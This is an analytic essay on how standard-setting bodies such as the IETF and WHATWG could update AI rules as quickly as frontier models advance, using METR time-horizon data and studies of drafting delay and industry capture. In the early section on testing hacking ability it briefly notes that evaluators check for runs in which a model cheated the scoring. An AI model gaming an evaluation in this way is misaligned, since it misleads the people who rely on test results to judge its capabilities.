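# How standard-setting bodies could update AI rules as fast as new models appear

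## What standard-setting bodies do and how far they lag behind AI models

A technical standard is a written specification of how something must be built, tested or managed. A standard-setting body is a public, private or mixed organisation that writes and revises standards. Standards specify the shape of a charging plug, the messages that a web browser and a server exchange, and the routines a company follows to protect its data. Governments and companies now want standards for artificial intelligence, such as an agreed way to test whether a model can break into computer networks. Standards usually take years to write, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, release new models every few months. These developers also employ many of the people who could write the standards quickly.

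Some standards describe interfaces, data formats or test procedures, while others describe how an organisation should run itself and handle its risks. The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, distinguish both kinds from the statements of AI principles that have multiplied over the past decade. A principle such as fairness or transparency gives an engineer little idea of what to build. Most standards come from deliberation in a dedicated body, though one firm's product can become a standard through popularity, as Nvidia's CUDA software did for training AI models. Some of these bodies are consortia of companies, while others also include academics and civil society groups. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership. Each body has its own rules on who sets the agenda, who votes and who owns the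 patents, and those rules affect what its standards require.

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes standards as soft law, along with certifications and codes of conduct, and statutes and government regulations as hard law. Hard and soft law often work together. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law requires the audit, but someone still has to specify what an adequate audit includes.

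Unlike people revising a standard, those drafting a first one must settle vocabulary, scope and method before they can argue about any number, and until they finish, a regulator has nothing precise to enforce. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act ran into this problem. The bill left the meaning of a "high-impact" system to regulations a ministry would write later, and critics objected that they could not judge rules that did not yet exist. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, attributes the bill's failure in 2025 to that gap. Faveri and colleagues attribute it to the suspension of Parliament, so the missing rules were perhaps only part of the cause.

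When people revise a standard, the existing text stays in force while they argue, and they can limit themselves to fixing the part that has gone wrong. But having a text in force also makes it easy to neglect updating it. American employers still work under federal guidelines from 1978 on how to show that a hiring test does not discriminate. The guidelines were written for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests. Just Security notes that neither Congress nor the responsible agency has produced an equivalent for machine-learning tools.

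### From evidence to a rule in force

Suppose a standards body wants to require developers to test every new model for dangerous hacking ability. Its evidence comes from experiments that evaluators finish on 1 January, in which the newest models take over a small company's network without human help.

The drafters must then decide what counts as a test. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working through a task, and adjust it on a small practice set. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, look for runs in which it cheated the scoring, and check that it was allowed enough text to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks. Any of these choices could change the result of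 the hacking test. A poor scaffold or a low text limit can make a capable model look harmless, so the draft has to specify such details or name someone with the authority to set them.

The body must then agree on the text. Many bodies decide by consensus, which means agreement with no sustained objection left unanswered. This is weaker than unanimity, so a developer that thinks the budget too generous can delay the text until the others have addressed its argument, but can't veto it. A board, a parent organisation or a public agency then approves the text after checking that the drafters followed the procedure and, where a law called for the standard, that the text meets the law's requirements. Finally, the rule comes into force on a set date, usually after developers have had time to prepare.

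A rule's update lag is the time between the evidence it rests on and the day it takes effect. If drafting lasts until the end of March, agreement until the end of April, approval until mid-May and preparation until 1 July, the evidence is six months old when the rule takes effect. The revision interval is the time from one version of the rule to the next, which is twelve months if the body replaces the rule every 1 July. A body with enough staff can begin the next version before the current one takes effect, so a long update lag does not by itself force a long revision interval.

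### The capture dilemma

Nearly every step in that sequence goes faster with the developers' help. They have the models before anyone else does, their engineers know which scaffolds work, and they can pay people to attend the meetings. They also control much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. A standard-setting body that accepted such terms might be unable to show its reasons for a threshold to the public or to the other developers who had to meet it.

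A rule-making body is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it is supposed to bind. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. If most of the people drafting the hacking test work for developers, they will tend to propose the scaffold they already use and a threshold they expect to pass. Just Security adds that industry participants have an incentive to keep specifications loose, and that standards bodies are often short of money for the work.

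A standard-setting body can be independent of industry but not of politicians, or the reverse. An agency staffed by civil servants may have no ties to developers but still rewrite its test when a minister asks, while a consortium-style body that developers fund and staff may ignore ministers. A single score for independence would hide this difference, which matters a good deal when governments want their countries' companies to win.

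Developers have the knowledge, the staff and the models, so the quickest way to write a rule is to let them write it. But a slow process also gives them influence. European standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline for the specifications on which the EU's AI Act relies, and Just Security argues that in such a gap companies decide for themselves what the law requires. Their internal documents then become the main material a court can consult when the first cases arrive. If a standards body spends years on its hacking test to limit developers' influence, the developers' own tests may become the accepted practice in the meantime.

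Mueller and Yoo accept much of this. They write that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that diverge from the public's, and that those best placed to represent public values tend to lack the technical fluency to write workable rules. They still favour private standards because they compare them with government regulation in practice, which is slow and short of expertise, and because they think careful design of the body can limit capture. Just Security sets a stricter requirement, that a regulator must be able to use the rule to judge a developer against something other than the developer's own choices. A privately written hacking test could meet that requirement if it fixed the tasks, the budget and the pass mark. Older standard-setting bodies offer decades of evidence on whether companies would agree to such a standard and keep agreeing as their models improved.

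### How fast the models change

The time between major model releases has become short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). On 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the successors to the company's 5.1 models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex before 20 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 before 10 April, the dates on which METR added its measurements of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November, when Hong (2026) compared it with Anthropic's newest model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

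METR's time horizon is a better guide to how much AI models have changed than a count of releases, which gives small and large upgrades the same weight. It is based on how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to that human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

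In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on 20 November that AI models' time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is faster than the doubling time of 196 days (about 6.4 months) that METR (2026) estimated for 2019 to 2025 in a January post, using an enlarged set of tasks.

Standard-setting bodies could struggle to write rules now for next year's models, because forecasts of AI progress can go out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra had already set that figure above the long-run trend. By 5 March, seven weeks later, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about twelve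 hours, and Cotra judged the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

### A yardstick for lag

The two intervals in the story of the hacking test, together with the doubling time, give a rough measure of how far any rule trails the technology. Let L be the update lag in months and T the revision interval. On the day a version takes effect its evidence is L months old. The evidence goes on ageing until the next version replaces it, T months later, by which time it is L + T months old. Its average age over the life of the version is therefore

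L + T/2

and if capability doubles every d months, it has grown over that average age by a factor of

2^((L + T/2)/d).

These examples assume that time horizons double every 3.6 months (d = 3.6). A very fast body, with an update lag of two months and a new version every three, uses evidence that is 3.5 months old on average, and time horizons roughly double in that time. The hacking test described above has a lag of six months and is revised yearly, so its evidence is twelve months old on average, and time horizons grow about tenfold in that time.

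| | Fast body: L = 2, T = 3 | Yearly body: L = 6, T = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of evidence on the version's first day | 2 months | 6 months |
| Growth in time horizon by then | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
| Average age of evidence | 3.5 months | 12 months |
| Growth over that age | about 2 times | about 10 times |
| Age of evidence on the version's last day | 5 months | 18 months |
| Growth in time horizon by then | 2.6 times | 32 times |

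A developer can release a model on any day, and one released just before the yearly revision is tested against a standard written by people who had seen only models with about a thirtieth of its time horizon. The average also slightly understates how far the slow body lags, because growth compounds and the mean growth factor across the whole year is nearer twelve than ten.

Cutting the update lag by a month lowers the average age of the evidence by a month, while cutting the revision interval by a month lowers it by only half a month. If approval keeps the update lag at six months, even a body that revised its rule every day would be working from evidence that predates a threefold rise in time horizons. A body that could turn evidence into a binding rule overnight, but did so only once a year, would also be working from evidence that was six months old on average.

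A lag of two months would be hard to achieve using public evidence alone. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic announced the model, but the observations in it dated from 23 September. Anthropic could review and edit the text in between. Outsiders therefore had to wait 47 days to read the findings, and a body that relied on them would have about two weeks left for drafting, agreement, approval and preparation. It could get more time only by seeing results before publication, which requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand them.

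METR's test tasks show how often a standard may need revising. METR, which can change its tasks without anyone's consensus, introduced its original set in March 2025, a larger one in January 2026 and another in November 2026, so the first two each lasted about ten months. On 8 May, well before the January set was replaced, METR added a warning that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable because the set had too few tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. A hacking test with a fixed list of tasks could have the same problem a few months after its approval, and every new model from then on would be rated maximally capable.

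### Limits of the yardstick

A model's time horizon does not measure how dangerous it is. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations that apply for it. Giving a stranger access to Mythos would be riskier, even though the two have the same underlying capability. A tenfold longer time horizon also does not mean ten times the harm. In hacking, the harm may depend on one particular step, such as finding a way into a well-defended network, that models fail at for years until a new release succeeds.

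Multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about two and thirty minutes, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. The leading models now have horizons of many hours, so the problem affects comparisons among them less than it affects the early part of METR's chart, though it is hard to be sure because there are few very long tasks.

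The individual measurements are also uncertain. The estimate of twelve hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake and cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%, while its figures for older models changed less. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that most of the human completion times for the November tasks are estimates. The yardstick is less affected by these problems because it uses only the rate of growth, so an error that inflates every model's time horizon by the same proportion cancels out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. For the yearly body, a change of that size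 turns a factor of ten into one between eight and thirteen. An error would not cancel out if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the growth rate would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

The choice of doubling time matters more. If time horizons double every seven months, the older pace, they have grown only 1.4 times since the fast body's evidence and 3.3 times since the yearly body's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that slower growth is closer to the truth for everyday work. Naam calculates that time horizons at 80% success projected from METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for tasks inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the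 projections implied. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted scores from a different index to make the comparison, but METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks.

The pace to assume depends on the subject of the rule. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models against them. Hacking is similar because it is easy to check whether the model got into the system. So 3.6 months is a fair assumption for the hacking test, but a much weaker one for a rule on a subject such as how models advise distressed users, where nobody has comparable measurements over time.

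Some rules hardly age at all. The rule "Before each release, an outside tester must examine the model for hacking ability by the best available methods" mentions no capability level, so it would make as much sense in three years as it does today. New York's requirement of a fresh audit every year is partly similar, since it renews the evidence about each tool even if the text of the law doesn't change. The yardstick applies to rules that contain a list of tasks, a threshold or a description of what current models can do. Mueller and Yoo observe that detailed specifications give developers clear guidance but go out of date sooner. A rule without those details lasts longer but gives less guidance. Somebody has to decide, for each model, which methods are the best available and what result is bad enough to stop a release, and if the rule doesn't specify who, the developer will decide.

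## Open drafting by consensus: the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains most of the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet, including TCP/IP, which carries data, and TLS, which encrypts it. Its participants have worked in public since the late 1980s. Anyone can propose a draft or object to one, and most authors work in industry, often for companies that will build products using the resulting standard. The IETF archives its drafts and emails publicly, so researchers can measure how long agreement takes and who writes the drafts.

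### From draft to RFC

A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft. Anyone can post one to a public repository, and it expires after six months unless its authors revise it. To become a standard, the draft needs a working group, a committee whose charter limits it to specific tasks. A board of longtime participants, the Internet Engineering Steering Group, approves each new working group, partly to stop people from taking the same idea to one group after another until one accepts it.

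Once a working group adopts a draft, participants argue about it on a mailing list and at meetings, and the authors post revised versions. When the chair judges that the group agrees, the group gets a last call for comments. The steering group then opens a second last call to the whole IETF, gathers reviews from specialists in fields such as routing and network operations, and ballots its members. It can send the draft back. After approval, copy editors prepare the text, the authors check it, and it comes out as a Request for Comments, or RFC. Some RFCs are standards, while others only offer information or describe an experiment.

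An RFC's text never changes after publication, so anyone who wants to revise a standard has to take a new draft through the same steps. In 2020, more than 30% of new RFCs extended or replaced an older one, according to *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021).

Version 1.3 of TLS went through all of this. According to Huitema (2021), *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, the working group posted the first draft on 17 April 2014 and went through 29 versions. The IETF-wide last call began on 15 February 2018, the steering group approved the text on 21 March, and the RFC appeared on 10 August. The whole process took 1,576 days, and the draft spent 1,400 of them in the working group. Participants used that time to build and test several implementations, and researchers checked the protocol's security with formal proofs.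 Trial deployments then exposed problems when the specification was almost ready, which created more work.

### Rough consensus and running code

At a 1992 meeting, David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, said the IETF rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Participants still use the latter phrase to describe how they work.

Rough consensus has no formal definition. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) describes it as the dominant view of a working group, with support from well over 51% of the active participants. The chair decides whether the group has reached it, often after asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. The chair must also make sure that the group has addressed the objections.

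People take part in the IETF as individuals, even when an employer pays them to do it full-time, and governments have no reserved seats. APNIC Labs' *Running Code* explains Clark's remark as a rejection of the usual standards meeting, where delegates vote on behalf of their organisations. At the IETF, a proposal was supposed to succeed because it made sense to other engineers.

"Running code" means that a proposal should come with working software. When two programmers build the same protocol from the same text, they soon discover where they have read it differently. Adoption is voluntary, so a specification that nobody finds useful has no effect, even if the steering group approves it.

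In the 1980s the main rival to TCP/IP was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols that international standards organisations developed through committees of national delegations. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares the two efforts in a study of newer protocols for AI agents. The European Community, national telephone administrations and large manufacturers such as IBM supported OSI. Its committees tried to complete the formal specifications before anyone had implemented them, and reconciling so many interests made the specifications enormously complex. Companies then struggled to make products that worked together. By the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. The web made TCP/IP practically impossible to displace, and governments in the United States and Europe let their OSI requirements fade.

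TCP/IP's success over OSI is good evidence for building a technology before standardising it, but weaker evidence for the IETF's consensus process. TCP/IP's designers published its specifications in 1981, five years before the IETF existed, and the American defence department paid for much of the early work. Universities were using TCP/IP while the OSI committees were still negotiating.

The IETF also changed after it succeeded. *The Making of an RFC in today's IETF* (Huston, 2020) argues that RFCs used to describe working software but now prescribe what software must do, so reviewers focus too much on the precision of the text. Huston, chief scientist of the Asia Pacific internet address registry, had co-written a draft that took 29 months and 22 revisions and still contained errors. Correcting them properly could have meant another full round of review. Huston proposed publishing quickly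 and fixing mistakes later, as the early IETF did. This is one frustrated author's account, but IETF-wide figures also show a slowdown.

### How long agreement takes

McQuistin and colleagues collected 8,711 RFCs published up to the end of 2020 and 2.4 million emails. For the 5,707 RFCs with detailed records, they measured the time from first draft to publication. The median rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Delay correlated strongly with the number of revisions, which suggests that the extra time goes into changing the text. The median page count stayed about the same, so longer documents were not the reason. Newer RFCs cite more earlier documents and contain more binding requirements per page, but neither measure correlated strongly with delay.

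More discussion may partly explain the delay. The share of authors who exchanged emails with more than 25 people in a year rose from 5.5% in 2000 to almost a quarter in 2015. McQuistin and colleagues suggest that these conversations lead to more drafts, but they did not test whether the conversations cause the delay.

Huitema examined fewer documents in more detail. He picked 20 RFCs at random from 2018, traced each one's history and asked authors what had delayed it. For comparison, he also took random samples of 20 RFCs each from 1998 and 2008.

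| Year of sample | Fastest quarter (days) | Median (days) | Slowest quarter (days) | Average meeting attendance per RFC published that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 169 | 365 | 442 | 8.0 |
| 2008 | 869 | 1,081 | 1,675 | 3.8 |
| 2018 | 715 | 1,221 | 1,537 | 5.1 |

The median in 2018 was more than three times that of 1998, but most of the increase had happened by 2008. Samples of 20 are too small for precise comparisons. The last column only roughly indicates how much attention each document received, but it suggests that more people were available to review each draft in 1998.

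The 2018 RFCs took an average of three years and four months, excluding three documents that bypassed the working groups. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would double eleven times in that period. The drafts spent about two years and nine months in a working group or on the way to one, then three to four months in IETF-wide review and another three to four in editing. So even if a working group agreed on a text the day someone proposed it, the remaining steps would take about seven months. The quickest standard in the sample, an eight-page extension to a web protocol, took 327 days, including 123 after the working group had finished.

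Some of this time was idle. One document waited 280 days between its last call and approval, mostly because the steering group had to settle how to classify an older RFC and for a while nobody was pushing the discussion. It then waited 99 days for the authors' final check, which is supposed to take 48 hours, because one author was busy serving on the steering group. Another RFC took more than four years, and its authors told Huitema that they had not pressed hard for it. A body with paid staff and a deadline could avoid many such waits without giving up consensus.

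In the more recent *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, Huston (2024) gives a much higher estimate of six to eight years, about four times as long as twenty years earlier. Huston doesn't explain the calculation in the slides, and the figure is hard to reconcile with either of the other studies. The slides also give the average age of drafts in the repository in February 2024 as 825 days, compared with about 750 days in Huston's August 2020 figures. The age of unfinished drafts is not the same as the time to publication, but a rise of about 10% looks more like a gradual increase than a doubling.

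### Why the dates mislead

The time from first draft to RFC often overstates the update lag, because authors keep adding evidence as they revise. Some of the evidence behind TLS 1.3 came from trials near the end of its four years of drafting. Engineers can also use a protocol before its RFC appears. Linux included CUBIC, a method of controlling how fast a computer sends data over a busy network, soon after its invention in 2005. The first draft of its specification appeared in 2014, and an IETF working group adopted it in 2015. The RFC took 1,214 days, but the work was a low priority because several operating systems already used CUBIC.

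A group writing the hacking test from the previous section could benefit in the same way. Evaluators could try each draft on the newest models, and the group could adjust the tasks until shortly before its last call, so the test would reflect recent evidence even after three years of drafting. Keeping the test current during the seven months of review and editing would be harder, because reviewers at that stage expect corrections, not new content. METR's time horizons would nearly quadruple over those months.

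The dates can also understate the delay. An RFC that advised against two outdated encryption algorithms officially took 548 days, but it replaced a similar draft that had stalled in another working group. Software makers were then slow to remove the algorithms. The IETF published the specification for encrypted web connections in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use them by default, Bucknall and colleagues report. Voluntary adoption took far longer in that case than any drafting process, because many website owners found the required certificates expensive and difficult to install and lost little by going without them.

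These studies of delay measure only the drafts that became RFCs. Huston counted 39,719 drafts since June 1989, of which about one in five became RFCs. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) uses a statistical model of when authors give up to estimate that 60% of IETF proposals are good enough to publish, but that only a third of the good ones survive review, which also implies about one in five. The median of 1,170 days is therefore the time a successful proposal takes. Someone who needs a rule by a certain date also has to consider the chance that the group never agrees on one.

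Huitema's sample includes an example of such a failure, a draft on using passwords with TLS. The draft reached its working group in September 2012, failed to win consensus at its last call, and sat unused from 2013 until an official ended the attempt in 2016. It is in the sample only because its author then published it through a separate route, without the IETF's endorsement.

### Whether commercial conflict causes the delay

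Frontier developers would probably fight over a test that could delay their products. In a working paper later published in the *American Economic Review* (2012), Simcoe tried to measure how much such fights had slowed the IETF.

It starts from a model in which each member of a committee has a favourite technology. Every round, the members can accept the best proposal so far or wait for a better one. Some waiting is useful because the proposals improve. But if the winner also gains privately, for instance by collecting royalties or avoiding a redesign, the others have a reason to hold out for their own versions. They will hold out too long unless the winner has a cheap way to compensate them.

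The data cover 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, when the internet changed from a research network into a business. The private-sector share of participants rose from roughly half to more than 80%. For each working group, Simcoe calculated the share of organisations on its mailing list with commercial internet addresses (ending in .com or .net) and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

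Simply comparing groups with high and low ratios could mislead, because companies may be drawn to harder technical problems that would take longer anyway. Simcoe therefore used the RFCs that are not standards as a control group. They come from the same committees and go through the same review, but they carry no endorsement, so a company gains little by blocking one. If hard problems or slow chairs were responsible, both kinds of document should take longer as commercial participation rises. In simplified form, the equation is

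T = αS + βD + τ(S × D) + controls

where T is the number of days a draft took, S is 1 for a standard and 0 for any other RFC, and D is the commercial share in percentage points. The term β captures delay that goes with commercial participation in both kinds of document, and τ captures the additional delay for standards.

The main estimate of τ was 7.8 days for each percentage point of commercial participation, with a standard error of 1.9. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months for a typical standard. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents only within the same working group. It rose to 12.3 days, with much more uncertainty, in a version designed to account for authors who give up on a controversial standard and publish it as an informational document instead. For that version, Simcoe used the number of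 words such as "MUST" and "SHALL" in the first draft to gauge what the authors originally intended.

The effect was strongest in the working groups on applications and data transport, where the technology was changing fastest. Standards with an academic or nonprofit author took about five months longer, relative to the control group, than those from companies alone. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, since they usually care about one or two standards and can't offer concessions in other markets.

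The study assumes that nobody fights over informational documents, which it uses as a control. That seems roughly right, and if it is wrong, the true effect is probably larger. The study also leaves much of the slowdown unexplained. Standards took 49 days longer each year, but informational documents also took 31 days longer, so removing commercial conflict would not have restored the IETF's early speed.

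### Who writes the drafts and who controls them

The same archives contain some evidence on independence. McQuistin and colleagues found that the ten largest affiliations supplied 25.6% of RFC authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was the largest in every year and employed around 12% of authors in 2020, when Huawei employed 7.1% and Google 3.8%. The academic share rose from 8.1% to 13.6%. Around 30% of each year's authors were writing their first RFC. The affiliation figures leave out the fifth of authors whose employer is unknown.

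Authorship has become more concentrated, but no company comes close to a majority. The ten largest employers also have competing interests. Cisco and Huawei, for example, compete for the same customers, and each has reason to object if the other tries to write its own products into a standard. This protection would be weaker for the hacking test, because frontier developers compete fiercely but would all find a lenient pass mark convenient. A count of authors by company would not reveal that shared interest.

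Writing a draft also does not amount to controlling it. The working group can change the text, and according to Huston, one member of the steering group regarded named authors as editors of a document that belonged to the working group. A company that writes none of the draft can still delay the standard by objecting to it, or make it irrelevant by refusing to implement it. The high share of new authors shows that outsiders can get in, although many of them may be new employees of the same companies. Authorship is probably better evidence of who can afford to do the work, and of who chooses the first wording that everyone else must argue against, than of who controls the standard.

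The IETF's method of choosing leaders offers some protection against a takeover. A nominating committee of ten randomly drawn volunteers appoints the steering group and other senior bodies. People can qualify for the draw by attending three of the last five meetings. A petition by 20 qualified people can start proceedings to remove a leader. A company that wanted to control the appointments would need many of its people in the pool, and would still depend on the luck of the draw. It could improve its odds by sending many employees to meetings, an expense that individuals and small charities can't easily match.

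Bucknall and colleagues report accusations of corporate capture on these grounds, along with complaints that confrontational arguments drive nonprofit organisations away. They also cite a finding that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. The IETF is much more clearly independent of politicians, since governments have no formal role in its decisions. It is only weakly independent of industry as a whole, but it has been fairly good at preventing any one company from dictating a result. This is part of the reason for Simcoe's extra months, because rivals who can delay each other will sometimes do so.

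### AIPREF: the process applied to AI

Many website owners want to tell AI companies whether their pages may be used, for example to train a model, and in late 2024 the IETF took up the question of how they could do so. The AI Preferences working group, or AIPREF, had two specifications to write. One was a vocabulary for stating these preferences, and the other was a way of attaching them to content, such as through robots.txt, a file that gives instructions to the programs that collect web pages. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page lists technical enforcement as outside the group's scope, so the standard would leave others to decide whether to respect a stated preference.

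The working group was chartered quickly. The first proposed charter, the IETF's *AI Preferences* (2024), is dated 27 November. The IETF's *AI Preferences* ballot record shows that steering group members entered blocking votes in mid-December, including one over a point that the objector called easy to fix. By 7 January 2025 the working group had an approved charter and until the end of August, less than eight months, to send both specifications to the steering group. The documents in Huitema's sample took about two years and nine months to reach that stage.

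In July 2025 the group still seemed close to meeting its deadline. Open Future, whose proposal the vocabulary grew out of, reported in *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) that a two-day meeting had largely confirmed the approach and that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus, with two issues open. But the last call failed, and by November the group was "back to square one", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated record that accompanies the official minutes. The chairs had by then moved the deadline to August 2026.

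The dispute was about what the terms should cover. Earlier drafts had separate categories for AI training and generative AI training. Search companies pointed out that they train and use models to produce ordinary search results, so a publisher who refused AI training might disappear from search as well. The editors proposed new categories, but each was disputed. Some participants wanted a general category for automated processing, so that publishers could refuse uses nobody had thought of yet. Others objected that it would also cover screen readers and captioning tools for disabled people. A category for AI output raised the question of who must respect a preference once one AI agent has passed the content to another. By the end of two sessions in November, the group had agreed to treat search separately but had no consensus on automated processing.

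The following spring, the group was removing terms to get something finished. At a March 2026 meeting, its chair, Mark Nottingham, said that much of the contentious vocabulary was gone, but that participants made progress at special meetings and little between them (IETF, 2026). On 14 April, fifteen months after the charter and more than seven months after the original deadline, participants were still reviewing which uses the vocabulary should address, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026).

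The drafts had not reached the steering group's final review or the copy editors, so neither caused any of this delay. Some of it came from the same kind of idle time that Huitema found. Most of it seems to have come from the kind of conflict in Simcoe's model, since publishers, search engines and AI companies stood to gain or lose from what the group decided. They had more at stake because the result might gain legal force. One participant argued that the European Commission would probably treat it as binding through the code of practice under its AI Act, though another disputed that current law made any of the work mandatory.

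Running code could not settle the matter either. Engineers can test whether two programs read a robots.txt file the same way, but no test shows whether a news site should be able to refuse AI summaries and still appear in search results. Several participants said legislators should decide such questions. The process prevented either side from imposing its definitions, but it also left the definitions unsettled. One participant warned that if the document failed to define something, people would interpret it as they wished.

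The hacking test would raise both kinds of question. A working group could find out by experiment which scaffold gets the most out of a model, or how many runs produce a stable score, and engineers from rival developers might agree on the answers fairly quickly. But an IETF-style group would probably stall on the pass mark, because it would determine who may release a product. The group would do better to write the method and leave the pass mark to somebody with the authority to set it.

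## Standards revised continuously by the companies that use them

An IETF working group has to answer anyone who raises a serious objection. Other standards belong in practice to the companies that build products from them, which can change the text as soon as enough of them agree. HTML, the language of web pages, has had both a slow committee process and a fast one run by browser makers.

### How browser makers took over HTML

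The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation, used to publish HTML in numbered versions. By 2004 it had largely lost interest in HTML and was working on a stricter variant, XHTML. Participants at a W3C workshop voted 11 to 8 against extending HTML to support web applications, according to a history published by O'Reilly. People from the browser makers Apple, Mozilla and Opera then set up the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to extend HTML themselves.

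The W3C resumed work on HTML in 2007. Redmond Magazine's *HTML5 W3C Recommendation* (2014) reports that settling 4,000 errors, ambiguities and controversies took 45,000 messages. HTML5 came out in October 2014, fifteen years after HTML4.

WHATWG gave up on numbered versions in 2011. In *HTML is the new HTML5*, Hickson explained that demand for new features was so high that the group would have to keep adding them before it could call HTML5 complete. HTML therefore became a living standard, a text that editors change continuously and never finish. One reader objected that a specification has to stay fixed so that contracts can refer to it. Another reader, who worked at Opera, replied that browser makers always follow the latest text and have no use for snapshots.

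From 2012, WHATWG maintained a living standard while the W3C kept publishing versions. The History of the Web's *When Standards Divide* calls the difference mostly semantic, but by 2019 the W3C considered it harmful to have two texts both presented as authoritative. Under the agreement they signed that May (W3C, 2019), WHATWG develops HTML and freezes a copy about every six months, which the W3C can review and endorse as its own. If the W3C objects, it can raise the dispute with WHATWG's leaders, ask technical advisers for an opinion, and finally withhold its endorsement. As a last resort it may publish a different version, but WHATWG may then end the agreement. Browser makers would presumably keep following the living standard, as they did before 2019.

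### How one change gets in

Anyone can propose a change on WHATWG's public issue tracker, without a membership or a fee. WHATWG's *Working Mode* requires a new feature to have support from at least two implementers, the organisations that build browsers. Ideally they say they want to build it soon, although this doesn't commit them to anything. Somebody then writes the new wording and automated tests that show whether a browser follows it, and files a bug report against every browser that fails. Other community members review the change, usually for a week or more if it is major. Finally the editor, who alone can alter the text or appoint deputies to do so, adds the change to the standard.

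Continuous revision makes the revision interval practically zero, so the age of the text depends only on the update lag. Most of that lag probably comes early, while a proposer looks for two browser makers who want the feature. Some people found it so hard to get a clear answer from browser makers that WHATWG created an optional track with numbered stages. WHATWG (2025) reported that after more than a year, one proposal on the track had reached the standard and seven were at earlier stages, though many other changes had gone in by the ordinary route.

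WHATWG made the tests a requirement because browsers had sometimes ignored its changes to the text. In 2007 it altered a rule on how browsers write out preformatted text. Opera adopted the new rule in 2012. Firefox's engine adopted it in 2016, but its developers removed it after finding that it broke existing pages, according to WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017). Nine years after WHATWG changed the text, browsers still did not agree on the behaviour.

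When contributors disagree, the editor chooses the option that seems most likely to win support from several browser makers. Contributors who think the editor has misjudged that support can appeal to a steering group of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which has the final say on everything WHATWG does. WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) admits only organisations that develop a major browser engine and distribute it widely, and existing members must agree unanimously to add another. Opera helped found WHATWG but has no seat. If the group votes, a decision needs a two-thirds majority, which means three of the four companies. A company that loses the vote can still build something else into its browser.

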